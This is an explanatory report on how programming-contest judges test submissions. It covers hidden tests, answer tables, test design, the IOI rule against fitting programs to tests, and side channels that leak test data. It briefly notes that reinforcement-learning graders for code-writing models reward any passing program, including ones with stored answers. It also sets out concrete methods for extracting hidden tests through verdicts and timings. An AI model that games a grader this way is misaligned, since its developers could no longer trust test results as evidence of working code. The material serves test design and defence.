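# Hidden test data and precomputed answer tables in competitive programming judging

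## How an automatic judge decides, and where answer tables come in

In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve set problems within a few hours. Each problem's statement describes the task and the range of allowed inputs, and includes a few sample tests, which are inputs with their correct outputs. Contestants upload their source code, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden tests, which are input files they have not seen. The judge reports a verdict, such as "accepted", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces such systems back to Stanford University in 1961.

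A judge checks what a program prints and measures how much time and memory it uses, but it doesn't check how the program got its output. A contestant can therefore work out answers before submitting, write them into the source code as data and have the program look them up. This data is called a precomputed answer table, and it can be a sound solution or a way of cheating the tests, depending on which answers it holds.

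When a company trains a language model to write code by reinforcement learning, a judge of this kind (a coding RL grader) runs the model's programs, and its score is the reward. Training then favours any program that passes the tests, including one that uses stored answers. Contest organisers have long dealt with this problem.

### Three contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. Under the ICPC World Finals rules, three teammates share one computer and have five hours to work on ten or more problems. The judge accepts or rejects each attempt, with no partial credit. Teams rank by problems solved and then by total time, and every rejected attempt at a problem adds 20 minutes if the team later solves it. Almost 61,000 students from 103 countries competed in the current season's regional contests, and ICPC has scheduled the season's finals for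 April 2027 in Dubai.

Secondary school pupils compete individually in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Nearly 400 of them from more than 90 countries met in Tashkent in August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The IOI rules set three tasks on each of two days, with 100 points per task. Each task divides its points among subtasks, which are groups of tests with their own input limits. A subtask normally earns the score of its worst test, so a program that fails one test can lose all the points for that subtask. A correct program that is too slow for large inputs can still earn the points for subtasks with small inputs.

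The website Codeforces holds online rounds about once a week, most of them two to three hours long. Its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, set out the default rules in a post. During a round, the site runs each program on a small set of tests called pretests. After the round, it runs the surviving programs on the full set, called system tests. Contestants can also submit inputs, called hacks, meant to break each other's programs. In a 2024 guide to the scoring, the user djm03178 warns newcomers that a program that passes the pretests may still be wrong, though the pretests in recent rounds tend to be strong.

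### Counting primes

Suppose a program must read a whole number n and print how many primes there are up to n. The problem statement guarantees that n is between 1 and 10,000 and gives two samples, n = 10 with answer 4 and n = 100 with answer 25. The judges also have 20 hidden tests.

The first program uses a general algorithm, the sieve of Eratosthenes. It lists the numbers up to n, crosses out the multiples of every prime whose square is at most n, and counts what remains.

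```python
n = int(input())
prime = [True] * (n + 1)
p = 2
while p * p <= n:
    if prime[p]:
        for m in range(p * p, n + 1, p):
            prime[m] = False
    p += 1
print(sum(prime[2:]))
```

The second program prints the sample answers for the sample inputs and 0 for every other input. Because 0 happens to be right for n = 1, the program is correct on three of the 10,000 allowed inputs.

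```python
n = int(input())
if n == 10:
    print(4)
elif n == 100:
    print(25)
else:
    print(0)
```

The third program contains no method for finding primes at all. Its author ran a sieve at home for every n up to 10,000 and pasted the results into the source as one long list, about 41,500 characters of digits and commas. (The dots below stand for the rest of it.)

```python
answers = [0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, ...]
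print(answers[int(input())])
```

### From upload to verdict

Wasik and colleagues divide judging into submission, assessment and scoring. At submission, the judge compiles the source code, translating it into a form the machine can execute. For a Python program, Codeforces only checks that the file is valid Python. If this step fails, the verdict is "compilation error", for which an ICPC team receives no penalty. The IOI limits compilation to 10 seconds and 512 MiB of memory. Wasik and colleagues list code that forces a very long compilation among the known attacks on judges.

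Next the judge runs the program separately on each test, with time and memory limits on every run. Judges now usually do this in a sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the system. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICPC judges choose the time limit. They time their own solutions, including some that are deliberately too slow, and set the limit between the slowest one that should pass and the fastest one that should fail.

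On Codeforces, a program passes a test if it exits normally, stays within the time and memory limits, and prints the correct answer. A crash gives "runtime error", exceeding a limit gives "time limit exceeded" or "memory limit exceeded", and incorrect output gives "wrong answer".

Kattis' *Problem Package Format*, a specification for storing contest problems, pairs every input file with an answer file. The default checker splits the program's output and the stored answer into tokens (strings of characters between spaces) and compares them one by one, so a little extra space does no harm. ICPC (2024) told its World Finals teams that a stray blank at the end of a line is fine but a gigabyte of blanks is a wrong answer. For decimal numbers, the judges can set a tolerance. For problems with many right answers, such as "print any shortest route", they write their own checker, which reads the input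 as well as the output. Counting primes needs neither a tolerance nor a custom checker, because the answer is one whole number. If it is 25, "25" passes and "the answer is 25" fails.

The judge then turns the test results into a verdict. In the Kattis format, judging stops by default at the first failed test, since one failure is enough for rejection. The IOI instead needs a score for each subtask.

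All three prime-counting programs pass the samples. The sieve then passes each hidden test in a fraction of a second, and the judge accepts it. If the first two hidden inputs are 1 and 2, the second program passes on 1 by luck but prints 0 for 2, where the answer is 1, so the judge returns "wrong answer". The judge accepts the third program, which does less work per run than the sieve, because its output doesn't show that it never searches for primes.

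### Why judges test instead of proving

Verhoeff and colleagues acknowledge that contest judges want formally correct programs but judge them by testing. Forišek (2006), in *On the Suitability of Programming Tasks for Automated Evaluation*, considered alternatives to testing. Contestants could supply a proof with each program, but a formal proof is usually far more complex than the algorithm, and the event would become a contest in writing proofs. Experienced teachers could read the solutions, as they do in the early rounds of the Slovak olympiad, but at an international event this takes too long, runs into the language barrier and leaves room for human error.

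The judge also cannot simply work out whether a submitted program always agrees with the reference solution. No algorithm can decide this for programs in general. Contest inputs are finite, which makes the question decidable, but Forišek shows that it is still NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is both exact and always fast. He starts with a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and adds a few lines to the top of the reference solution. These lines read the first n bits of the input as values for the variables and print a wrong answer if the formula is true. The altered program has a bug exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast and exact bug detector would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

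That leaves testing, which can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none, as Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* in a line programmers still quote. He allowed an exception, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* discusses. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a judge can establish that a program is correct by testing every one. Prime counting with inputs up to 10,000 would take only 10,000 runs. Most contest problems have far too many possible inputs for that. The ICPC guidelines give the example of a game level bounded by two curves with up to 100,000 corners each, and no judge could test every possible level.

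So passing 20 tests is evidence that a program is correct, but the strength of that evidence depends on the tests. Suppose the author of the sieve types `<` instead of `<=` in the line that begins with `while`. The program now fails only when n is the square of a prime (4, 9, 25 and so on up to 9,409), because it doesn't cross out n and so counts one prime too many. Only 25 of the 10,000 possible inputs are squares of primes, so 20 hidden tests drawn at random would miss them all about 95% of the time, and the judge would accept the faulty program.

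Wrong programs can score highly on the test data of real contests. Forišek examined the IOI tasks of 2003 to 2005, looking for incorrect programs that were easy to write and got high scores. On the 2004 task Farmer, a greedy program, which takes whatever looks best at each step, got more than 90 of 100 points. On Artemis, from the same year, a brute-force search that stopped just before the time limit got 80.

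The scoring partly caused this, because each test then carried its own points. Forišek's example is the task of finding the smallest number of colours for a planar map. The answer is never more than four, and one or two colours are easy to recognise, so a program can guess at random between three and four in the remaining cases and expect at least half the points. At the IOI, failing one test now normally loses the points for its whole group, and the same program would pass a group of 20 such tests only about once in a million attempts.

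Even with stricter scoring, tests can miss incorrect programs on some tasks. For example, a program can count how often a short text occurs in a long one by comparing numerical fingerprints instead of the texts themselves. Two different texts can share a fingerprint, so the program is wrong on some inputs. But if it picks its fingerprint function at random, test files prepared in advance will almost never reveal the error.

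### Tables for the tests and tables for every input

Stored answers are a separate issue from bugs. Suppose the author of the second program learns or guesses the 20 hidden inputs and adds their answers to the two from the samples. The judge now accepts that program, just as it accepts the third program with its list of 10,000 answers. Both are lookup tables, but the second program is right on at most 23 of the allowed inputs, while the third is right on all of them.

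Programmers tend to call both of these "hardcoding", which causes confusion. In this report the word means only the first, writing in answers to particular tests instead of using a method that works in general. The full table is a general method, though an inelegant one, because its author had to solve the problem for every allowed input and did the calculation before submitting instead of during the run.

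The IOI rules give a usable way to tell the two apart, which we will call the fresh-test check. They forbid contestants to reverse engineer the test data and build solutions around it, but count this as cheating only if the program would solve significantly fewer tests after the judges swapped the data for an equivalent set, such as one from a different random seed. If the hidden inputs came from a random generator, a new draw of 20 would usually include none of the 23 inputs that the fitted table contains, whereas the full table would solve as many tests as before.

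The check does not catch every incorrect program. The sieve with the mistyped `<` is wrong but was not fitted to the tests, and it would pass a fresh random draw about 95% of the time, just as it passed the original one.

Which kind of table a program contains depends on the problem statement as well as the code. If the statement allowed n up to a million, the third program's 10,000 answers would cover only 1% of the inputs, and it would pass only if the judges had carelessly kept every hidden test small. A table covering the full range would need nearly 6 megabytes of source code, which is more than contest judges' length limits allow. At an IOI with a subtask for n up to 10,000, however, the original table would earn that subtask's points legitimately. In an output-only task, the inputs are public and contestants submit the answers themselves, so a table fitted to the tests covers every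 input.

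## Preparing hidden tests that only a general program passes

Twenty random tests would miss the sieve with the mistyped `<` about 95% of the time. To catch such a program reliably, judges have to choose tests that target particular mistakes, then confirm that the tests catch them. Verhoeff and colleagues explain how in the judging guidelines, which the ICPC revised in June 2026 and lists on its *Contest Tools & Standards* page as official guidance for chief judges and problem authors.

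### What the problem author prepares

One person, the problem's "boss", takes responsibility for each problem and gives the chief judge seven things:

- the problem statement
- sample and secret test inputs with their expected outputs ("secret" is ICPC's word for hidden)
- an input validator, which is a program that checks that every test input obeys the statement
- a checker for the outputs, usually the judging system's standard one
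- several correct solutions in different programming languages, written independently
- in many cases, solutions that are too slow or wrong
- a short description of the intended method, which the judges can publish after the contest

The validator protects the contestants. They may assume that every input respects the stated limits, so their programs don't check. If a hidden test for the prime-counting problem contained n = 10,001, a correct program with room for 10,000 numbers could crash, and the judge would reject a team that had done nothing wrong. A validator for this problem takes four lines:

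```python
import re, sys
text = sys.stdin.read()
ok = re.fullmatch(r"[1-9][0-9]*\n", text) and int(text) <= 10000
sys.exit(42 if ok else 1)
```

The number 42 comes from the Kattis package format, which requires a validator to exit with code 42 if the input is valid and treats every other code as a failure. A validator that crashes or finishes without reaching its check therefore can't approve a file by accident.

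Other problems need longer validators. The guidelines give the example of Geometry Rush, in which a player moves diagonally up or down once a second between a jagged ceiling and a jagged floor. The program must print the lowest and highest points at which the player can reach the far side, or "impossible". The validator has to check the number of corners on each curve, the size of the play area, the range of every coordinate and the left-to-right order of the corners. The problem statement also guarantees that neither curve crosses itself, and verifying this takes a nontrivial algorithm. Authors can use *Checktestdata*, which checks each input file against a small grammar, but Verhoeff and colleagues warn that such tools may not check everything. Judges often write a validator in Python instead, or add the checks to one of their own solutions.

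Independent solutions guard against bugs in the judge's program that produces the expected outputs, since such a bug would make wrong answers official. Other judges also solve the problem, and the author doesn't tell them the intended method at first, so that they won't all make the same error. Under the guidelines, the solutions should cover at least two of three language families (C and C++, Java and Kotlin, and Python). A slow program that tries every possibility also helps, because it is usually simple enough to trust and the judges can compare its answers with those of the fast solutions on small inputs.

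Judges use slow and wrong solutions to check whether the tests work. To exclude an inefficient method, they have to write a cleverly coded program that uses it and confirm that it fails. Verhoeff and colleagues remark that such unintended solutions are sometimes surprisingly good.

### Storing the problem and checking it before the contest

All of this goes into one folder. For prime counting, a package in the Kattis format could look like this:

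```
countprimes/
  problem.yaml                      limits and other settings
  problem_statement/                the text of the problem
  data/sample/                      1.in, 1.ans, 2.in, 2.ans
  data/secret/                      01.in, 01.ans, 01.desc, ...
  input_validators/                 the four-line program above
  submissions/accepted/             sieve.py, sieve.cpp
  submissions/wrong_answer/         samples_only.py, sieve_less_than.py
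  submissions/time_limit_exceeded/  all_divisors.py
```

The optional `.desc` files record what each test is for, and contestants don't see them. ICPC uses a subset of the problem package format, and its *Problem Package Format Specification* page advises authors to ask the technical staff before relying on anything outside that subset.

Each folder under `submissions` sets the result that its programs must get. A program in `accepted` must pass every test. One in `wrong_answer` must print a wrong answer on at least one test without crashing or running too long, and one in `time_limit_exceeded` must be too slow on at least one. If `sieve_less_than.py` passes everything, the judges know before the contest that their tests are too weak. The newest version of the format adds more folders, including `rejected`, for programs that must fail, whatever the reason.

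An example package in Kattis' *Directory structure* shows how far judges take this. For a problem called heightprofile, it lists four accepted programs, five that are too slow and six that give wrong answers. The file names suggest that the slow ones all use the same inefficient method, two of them sped up with special processor instructions. One of the wrong ones has "unstable-sort" in its name, so somebody probably expected contestants to make that mistake.

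Kattis also distributes verifyproblem, a program that runs a complete check on a package. But a valid package needs only a settings file, a statement, one hidden test, one accepted solution and one validator. An author who supplies no wrong programs can therefore satisfy the format with tests that reject almost no incorrect submissions.

Validators and checkers can have bugs too. A draft version of the format lets authors include invalid inputs that at least one validator must reject and wrong outputs that the checker must reject. *Pisek* (Mareš and Skýpala, 2025) describes a task-preparation tool that goes further and runs custom checkers on randomly altered copies of the sample outputs, which often crashes a checker that reads its input carelessly.

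The IOI needs more of these programs because every subtask has to separate one level of solution from the next. IOI (2023) describes how the hosts of the 2022 olympiad prepared their tasks. For each task, one committee member wrote the test generator and someone else had to write the validator, so that one misreading of the statement could not affect both. The committee also wrote a solution for every subtask and checked that it failed the subtasks it was not meant to solve. Mareš and Skýpala's tool can run a similar check automatically.

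Four experienced contestants who had not seen the tasks tried them in July and early August 2022, and some still solved subtasks with programs that should have failed. The committee then changed the test data, the time limit or both. A few hours before the first contest day, members went through a final checklist and found that a downloadable sample for one task didn't match the printed statement.

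Judges have to find weak tests before the contest because there is little room to fix them later. According to Łącki's *ISC procedures and policies* (2022), a wrong program scoring points on weak tests is not by itself a sufficient reason for the IOI's scientific committee to change them during the contest. The committee may change tests that differ from what it had planned, for instance because a bug in the generator made the inputs much too simple. Łącki also lists as acceptable a program whose author knows that it fails on many valid inputs and hopes the tests don't include them, provided the author didn't learn this from the test data.

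### Choosing the tests

Judges combine several kinds of test because each catches different mistakes. For prime counting, a reasonable set would include these:

| Hidden test | Wrong program that it catches |
|---|---|
| Smallest input, n = 1 | Counts 2 automatically, then looks only at odd numbers, and so prints 1 instead of 0 |
| Largest input, n = 10,000 | Has a list with positions 0 to 9,999 and crashes when it needs position 10,000 |
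| Largest input, n = 10,000 | Tries every smaller number as a divisor of every number, about 50 million divisions, and runs out of time |
| Random values of n | Prints stored answers for the samples and 0 for everything else |
| Squares of primes, such as n = 25 and n = 9,409 | Uses the sieve with `<` and prints 10 instead of 9 for n = 25 |

The sieve passes all of these, and so does the table with all 10,000 answers.

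For Geometry Rush, Verhoeff and colleagues suggest levels with the fewest and the most corners, the smallest and largest play areas, curves that touch or cross, and levels where the lowest and highest finishing points coincide. A player who only grazes an obstacle loses, so touching curves can catch a program that uses `<` where it needs `<=`. The largest levels catch slow programs. A program that rechecks every corner at each step would do up to 100,000 × 200,000, or 20 billion, checks. The intended solution moves along both curves once and needs a few hundred thousand steps.

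Tests may fail to catch wrong programs if their inputs are too small. In the 2004 IOI task Hermes, a postman visits a series of points in order, and the program must find a short route from which he can see each of them. The statement said that half of the tests would have up to 80 points, but Forišek found that none of the tests in that half had more than 20, which was too few to make the inputs complicated. The organisers apparently knew of a simple greedy program that always takes the shorter of two possible next steps, and it scored only 10 points. But a contestant could score 45 with another wrong method, which runs the same program many times, reversing one choice in each run, and keeps the best route. A test aimed at one wrong program may miss a similar one, so judges do well to write several versions of each bad idea.

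Random tests usually come from a generator, a program that writes input files. Mareš and Skýpala require a generator to produce the same file every time it is given the same random seed, and their tool can check that a different seed produces a different file. This is mainly for the judges' convenience, but it also makes the fresh-test check practical, because judges can produce an equivalent set of tests just by changing the seed.

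### Making guesses fail

Some problems have so few possible answers that a program can pass a test by luck. If the answer is "yes" or "no", a program that picks one at random passes a single test with probability 1/2. It passes 20 independent tests with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. Verhoeff and colleagues warn about such problems and tell authors to prepare enough separate test files.

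A single file can have the same effect if it contains 20 questions and the checker accepts the output only when all 20 answers are right. At the World Finals, each file normally holds one test case, according to ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025). If a file holds several, the problem statement must give the maximum number.

At the IOI, scoring each subtask by its worst test has the same effect. If 20 yes/no tests form one subtask worth 100 points, a program that guesses randomly has an expected score of about 0.0001 points, compared with 50 if each test were worth 5 points on its own.

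The number of tests matters more when contestants can try again. The IOI rules allow 50 submissions per task and count the best result for each subtask. If a subtask has only five yes/no tests, a program that guesses afresh each time has about an 80% chance of passing it at least once in 50 attempts (1 − (31/32)^50). With 20 tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 21,000. These figures assume that the contestant learns nothing from failed attempts. The next section covers how much the judge reveals.

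The answers also need to be mixed. If all 20 were "yes", a program that always printed "yes" would pass. Even with 18 "yes" answers and two "no" answers, a program that randomly prints "yes" nine times out of ten has about a 1 in 670 chance of passing.

Sometimes it is easier to change the question. In the IOI task Artemis, contestants had to find a rectangle containing a given number of points. There were usually many such rectangles, so a brute-force search that stopped early was likely to find a good one, and this approach earned a score of 80. Forišek suggests asking instead for the number of smallest such rectangles, because a program then has to find them all.

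This arithmetic does not apply to a wrong method that is nearly always right, such as the sieve with the mistyped `<`. It would take more than 1,100 random tests to reduce that method's chance of passing to 5%, but the single test n = 25 always catches it.

### The "Binary codes" task

Nummenmaa, Mäkinen and Aho (2001), in *IOI'01 Competition*, published a backup task, written by Janne Kujala, for which the test plan and the scores of several trial programs are both available. Take a string of zeros and ones, such as 00110. Write down all its rotations, made by moving digits from the front to the back, and sort them alphabetically:

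```
row 1:  00011
row 2:  00110
row 3:  01100
row 4:  10001
row 5:  11000
```

The program receives only the last column, here 1 0 0 1 0, and must print the first row, 0 0 0 1 1. The string can have up to 1,000 digits.

The efficient solution sorts the last column, which gives the first column, 0 0 0 1 1. It then links the first row that starts with 0 to the first row that ends with 0, the second to the second, and so on, and does the same for the ones. Each link leads from a row to the same row with its first digit moved to the end. Following the links from the top row visits rows 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, and the first digits of those rows, in that order, are the answer.

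Kujala compared this with three other programs:

| Program | What it does | Always correct? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Follows the links | Yes | 100 |
| Iterative | Rebuilds the whole table one column at a time, sorting after each | Yes, but slow | 40 |
| Exhaustive | Tries every possible string in order | Yes, but extremely slow | 10 |
| Guesser | Counts the zeros and prints them all, followed by the ones | No | 15 |

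There were 20 tests at 5 points each. Thirteen were random strings of 300 to 1,000 digits, which separate the efficient program from the rest. Three were random strings of 5, 10 and 20 digits, so that slow but correct programs could earn some points. The last four had 100 digits each and were meant to expose mistakes in special cases: all zeros, all ones, alternating zeros and ones, and a block of zeros followed by a block of ones. Kujala chose the lengths so that the four programs would get exactly these scores.

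The guesser earns its 15 points on three of the special cases, where the string is all zeros, all ones, or zeros followed by ones. Its guess, which puts the zeros first, is right for those strings but wrong for the alternating string and all the random strings. It is also right for the printed example, so a contestant who tested only that example would see no problem.

Scoring each test separately therefore gave a program that makes no attempt to reconstruct the string more points than the exhaustive search, which would always find the right answer given enough time. The special cases were good tests for catching errors in serious solutions, but when each was worth 5 points on its own, those points were easy to get. If the judges had grouped just those four tests and scored the group by its worst result, the guessing program would have got nothing, because it fails on the alternating string.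 The Polish national olympiad commonly grouped its tests in this way. Forišek notes that such a group can combine large random inputs with small tricky ones so that most wrong methods fail, but that a contestant may then lose even more points for a minor bug.

### Judges that adapt their replies

In an interactive problem, the contestant's program exchanges messages with a program written by the judges. ICPC warns World Finals teams that the judges' program may choose its next message based on the team's earlier output, to expose errors.

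Suppose the task is to find a secret whole number from 1 to 1,000 with at most ten questions of the form "is it greater than k?". Ten questions are enough if each one halves the range, since 2^10 = 1,024. A simple judge program would fix the secret in advance, perhaps 1 in one test and 613 in another. A program that asks about 1, then 2, then 3 would find the secret in the first test after one question, and a program with 613 written into its source could pass the second without asking any.

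An adaptive judge program answers each question in whichever way leaves more numbers possible, instead of choosing a number in advance. After ten questions, the program that counts upwards has ruled out only ten numbers. If it then prints one of the other 990, the judge program can reject the answer, because a different number also fits all the replies so far.

A stored answer fails for the same reason, so there is no list of correct answers to copy. To pass, a program has to ask questions that leave only one possible number. A contestant could still write those questions into the source as a table with an entry for every series of replies, but a program using it would find every secret number and so be a general solution.

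Kattis' draft format also hides the test file from the contestant's program, which receives only what the judge program sends. Even for the samples, contestants see an example conversation instead of the input file.

Two tasks at the 2001 IOI were games against a judge program. Nummenmaa and colleagues report that the contestant could always win from the starting position, but that the judge program played perfectly and won whenever the contestant's program gave it a chance.

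Judges still have to choose the starting positions carefully. In the 2005 IOI task Rectangle, which amounts to a game with two heaps of tokens, players take turns removing up to half of one heap, and whoever cannot move loses. Forišek tried a program that makes the heaps equal whenever it can. Once they are equal, it can always win by copying each of the opponent's moves on the other heap. If it can't make them equal on its first move, it has no sound strategy. The heaps started similar in size in almost all the tests, and the program scored 70 points. It failed only on several small positions the judges had made by hand.

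## Limiting what verdicts reveal about the tests

Contestants can't see the hidden tests, but they can learn about them by submitting programs that fail on purpose. The trick is to choose a question about the input and write a program that fails in one way if the answer is yes and in another way if it is no. Suppose the prime-counting judge had only one hidden test. This program finds out whether its n is greater than 5,000:

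```python
n = int(input())
if n > 5000:
    print(1 // 0)    # division by zero, so the program crashes
print(-1)            # never a correct answer
```

"Runtime error" means yes and "wrong answer" means no. Each further submission can halve the remaining range. Since n has only 10,000 possible values and 2^14 is 16,384, 14 submissions are always enough to find it. The contestant can then work out the answer for that single n by any method, however slow, and submit a program that prints it. *fun with side channels* (2018) describes the same search against an imaginary grader for a function that squares numbers.

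Verdicts can act as a covert channel, which is security researchers' term for an unintended path for information. Forišek warns in *Security of Programming Contest Systems* that this channel works especially well when the answers are "yes" or "no", and that contestants can use it to write an incorrect program that still passes all the tests. In his view, organizers of some types of contest can't prevent the attack and can only weaken it by choosing carefully what to report and preparing good tests.

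Reporting less also makes it harder for honest contestants to find their bugs. The Codeforces user mt19937 felt sure of a solution to an ICPC regional problem about trees, but the program crashed on test 16, which the site didn't show. After several failed attempts to work around the crash, mt19937 resorted to generating random trees and running the program on them.

### Running times and memory use

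Many judges report how long a program ran and how much memory it used, and a program can control both. Mareš (2021), in *Security of Grading Systems*, estimates how much a contestant could learn this way, measured in bits (one bit is the answer to one yes/no question). In his example, the judge reports time and memory for each of ten tests, with limits of 5 seconds and 256 megabytes. A program can convey 8 bits by using any whole number of megabytes from 1 to 256. Running times vary a little from run to run, so he rounds them to the nearest tenth of a second, which leaves 49 distinguishable values, or about 5 bits.

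The total is 13 bits per test, or 130 bits per submission, compared with one bit from the program above. This is too little to copy the test data with a limited number of submissions, but Mareš points out that it is enough to learn input sizes and other basic characteristics. He suggests that judges report only summaries, such as the longest running time over all tests and the number of tests with each verdict.

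A contestant in a competition called Game of Codes used running times to extract the answers, and wrote about it in *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels*. Each problem had two or three hidden tests, and the site ranked programs by points and then by speed. The organisers had blocked network access, made the file system read-only and hidden the programs' output, but they published the running times.

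The contestant first needed a correct solution, because the site gave running times only for successful tests. The contestant then added a pause whose length depended on part of the answer. For example, a four-second pause meant that part of the answer was 4. On a problem called Invasion, the answer to the largest test was a sequence of 501 messages picked from the input. A script submitted programs one after another, each revealing the position of one more message. At about 15 seconds per submission, finding the whole sequence took two hours.

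The final program counted the messages in the input to identify the test, then printed the stored answer. It finished all the tests in 47 milliseconds, about ten times faster than the best honest entry. The organisers removed it from the ranking and announced that hardcoded solutions could not win prizes. A limit of 50 submissions would have stopped this method after a tenth of the largest test.

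Limits on feedback are useless if programs can open the test files. Mareš reports that judges have left secret inputs, and even the correct outputs, readable surprisingly often, usually because the system was badly configured. Modern sandboxes make it less likely that a running program can read these files, but the compiler often has wider access. One line in a C program can make the compiled program include any file the compiler can read.

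### What the three contests report

| Contest | What a contestant learns from a failed attempt | What discourages further attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ICPC | One reason for the whole submission | 20 minutes of penalty time for each rejected attempt, if the team later solves the problem |
| IOI | For each unsolved subtask, the number of one test and a reason | At most 50 submissions per task, and one a minute until the last 15 minutes |
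| Codeforces | The number of the first failed pretest and a reason | 50 points off for each earlier attempt at the problem |

Verhoeff and colleagues list four reasons for an ICPC rejection. One of them, a compilation error, does not depend on the tests. A team could use the other three to divide the range of n into thirds instead of halves and find n in nine attempts, which would add 180 penalty minutes. Twenty tests would take up to 180 rejected attempts, or 60 hours of penalty time.

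The time penalty alone does little to deter a team that can't solve the problem honestly. Teams are ranked by problems solved first and time second, so an extra solved problem outweighs almost any number of penalty minutes. The slow rate at which verdicts leak information protects the tests better, since a team has only five hours and one computer.

Under the default Codeforces rules that Mike Mirzayanov set out, some attempts carry no penalty. One that fails the first pretest doesn't count, though that pretest is normally the sample already printed in the problem statement. A contestant who eventually solves a problem also keeps at least 30% of its initial value. On a 500-point problem, seven earlier attempts are enough to reduce the score to that minimum, and further attempts don't lower it. But a table fitted to the pretests would be of little use, because the system tests decide the results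 after the round, when nobody can submit again.

A user of the contest site CodeChef wanted a similar separation for its "challenge problems", where programs compete to find the best solution. In *Suggestion for how to prevent reverse-engineering of challenge problems*, the user complains that contestants were working out the parameters of the test inputs. The user distinguishes inputs that give contestants a score during the contest from inputs that don't, and thinks the winner should be the program that does best on a random input.

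The IOI has no second set of tests, so the 50 submissions it allows run on the same data that decides the score. If a submission fails a subtask, the judge reports only the first of that subtask's lowest-scoring tests. Contestants don't see the input, their program's output or any running times. The test order never changes, however, so they know that test 7 is the same test every time. This helps someone extracting data as much as someone fixing a bug. The one-minute wait between submissions hardly matters, since a five-hour contest leaves room for far more than 50.

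### How much 50 submissions can reveal

An upper limit for the IOI is easy to calculate. Take a task with five subtasks of 20 tests each. The judge can give six reasons for a failure: the output is incorrect or only partially correct, the program ran out of time, the system killed it (for example for using too much memory), it ended with an error code, or it broke the rules for exchanging data with the judge. For each subtask there are therefore 20 × 6 + 1 = 121 possible reports, the last being that the program solved it. One choice out of 121 conveys at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9 bits, so 50 submissions can reveal at most

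$$50 \times 5 \times \log_2 121 \approx 1{,}730 \text{ bits}.$$

The exact figure depends on the task. At the 2025 olympiad, according to the IOI, the judge could report along with "incorrect" that the program had called one of the judge's functions too often or with invalid arguments. If the judge can give eight different reasons, the limit rises to about 1,830 bits. Subtasks with partial scores can leak much more, because the score also carries information. If a subtask is worth 20 points and the judge reports scores to two decimal places, the score could reveal up to 11 bits in addition to the test number and reason.

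A single large input, with 100,000 numbers of up to a billion each, contains about 3 million bits. All 50 submissions together could reveal at most 1,730 bits, less than a thousandth of that. But 1,730 bits is far more than the 100 bits needed to record the answers to 100 yes/no tests. It can also exceed the information in small inputs. An n between 1 and 10,000 takes 13.3 bits, so 100 hidden tests for counting primes would take at most 1,330 bits. Mareš advises task authors to avoid tasks whose inputs contain so little information.

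In practice a contestant would learn much less than the limit, because a program can't choose freely among the 121 reports. Suppose the answers are "yes" or "no" and the inputs are large. One straightforward method works like this:

1. The program reduces each input to a fingerprint, a number from 0 to 624 that it calculates from the whole input. It then fails every test on purpose.
2. The judge reports the first test of the subtask, with a reason that the program can choose from five ("partially correct" applies only to subtasks with partial scores). Four submissions reveal the fingerprint of test 1, since 5^4 = 625.
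3. The next program recognises test 1 by its fingerprint, prints "yes" for it and still fails the others. If the judge now reports test 2, the answer to test 1 is "yes". If it reports test 1 again, the answer is "no".
4. The contestant continues with test 2 in the same way.

When the guess in step 3 is right, the same submission also reveals the first piece of the next fingerprint, so each test takes about four and a half submissions. After 50 submissions, the contestant knows about 11 of the 20 answers in each subtask. Those answers would earn more than half of the subtask's points if every test carried its own points. But the subtask's score is that of its worst test, so the contestant still has to guess the other nine answers and has a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all right.

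A contestant whose program is already nearly right needs to correct only a few answers. If the program gives the wrong answer on only two of 20 tests, correcting those two raises the subtask score from zero to full points.

### The IOI rule against fitting programs to the tests

The IOI can't stop all leakage, so it also restricts what contestants may do with what they learn. This restriction is the basis for the fresh-test check, under which a program fitted to the tests counts as cheating only if it would solve "significantly fewer" tests from an "equivalent" set.

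Łącki explains that, as the scientific committee reads this rule, learning something about the tests is acceptable in itself, and a contestant may use it for debugging. For example, a contestant may add a line that crashes the program when an assumption about the input fails, although the program at the start of this section extracts information in the same way. A contestant may also tune a setting that affects only speed, or use different methods for different kinds of input, as long as they didn't use the test data to decide how to divide the inputs.

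Code that singles out an individual test is highly suspicious. Łącki gives the example of a condition that holds only if the input has exactly 31,337 elements and one particular element is 42, which nothing in a problem statement would lead a programmer to write.

Judges can run the fresh-test check with only the program and a way to make new tests, without knowing what the contestant intended. Here is how four programs would do if the judges drew 20 random values of n and then 20 more. The first three count primes, and the last checks whether n is prime instead.

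| Program | Original tests solved | Fresh tests solved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Table fitted to the 20 hidden inputs and the samples | 20 | 0.05 |
| Table with the answers for all 10,000 inputs | 20 | 20 |
| Stored answers for n up to 100, sieve for larger n | 20 | 20 |
| Always prints "no", and was lucky with the original tests | 20 | 17.5 |

The check gives clear results for both tables. It rightly clears the program with the special case for small n, because the stored answers are correct for every n up to 100 and the contestant could choose that boundary without knowing anything about the tests. A line that prints 900 for n = 7,000, added because 7,000 appeared in a hidden test, would look suspicious, but it would be harmless in front of a correct sieve, which also gives 900.

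The lucky program is harder to classify. Only 1,229 of the numbers up to 10,000 are prime, so a program that always prints "no" is right 88% of the time and has about a 7% chance of passing 20 random tests. It would do worse on a fresh set, but its author extracted nothing and so did not break the rule. Suppose instead that the original tests included two primes, and that a contestant found them through the judge's feedback and added "yes" for those two numbers. This program breaks the rule, but it also passes all 20 original tests and, on average, about 17.5 fresh ones. The check gives the same result for both programs, so the committee would have to look at the code and the earlier submissions to tell them apart.

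It could also dispute whether a drop from 20 to 17.5 is "significant", since the rule sets no threshold. The program passes an eighth fewer tests, but the loss in points is far larger if the 20 tests form one subtask worth 100 points, because the program would get all 100 on the original tests and only about 7 on average on fresh ones. The rule refers to tests, which favours the contestant here. Judges can at least remove chance from the result by running the program on many fresh sets instead of one.

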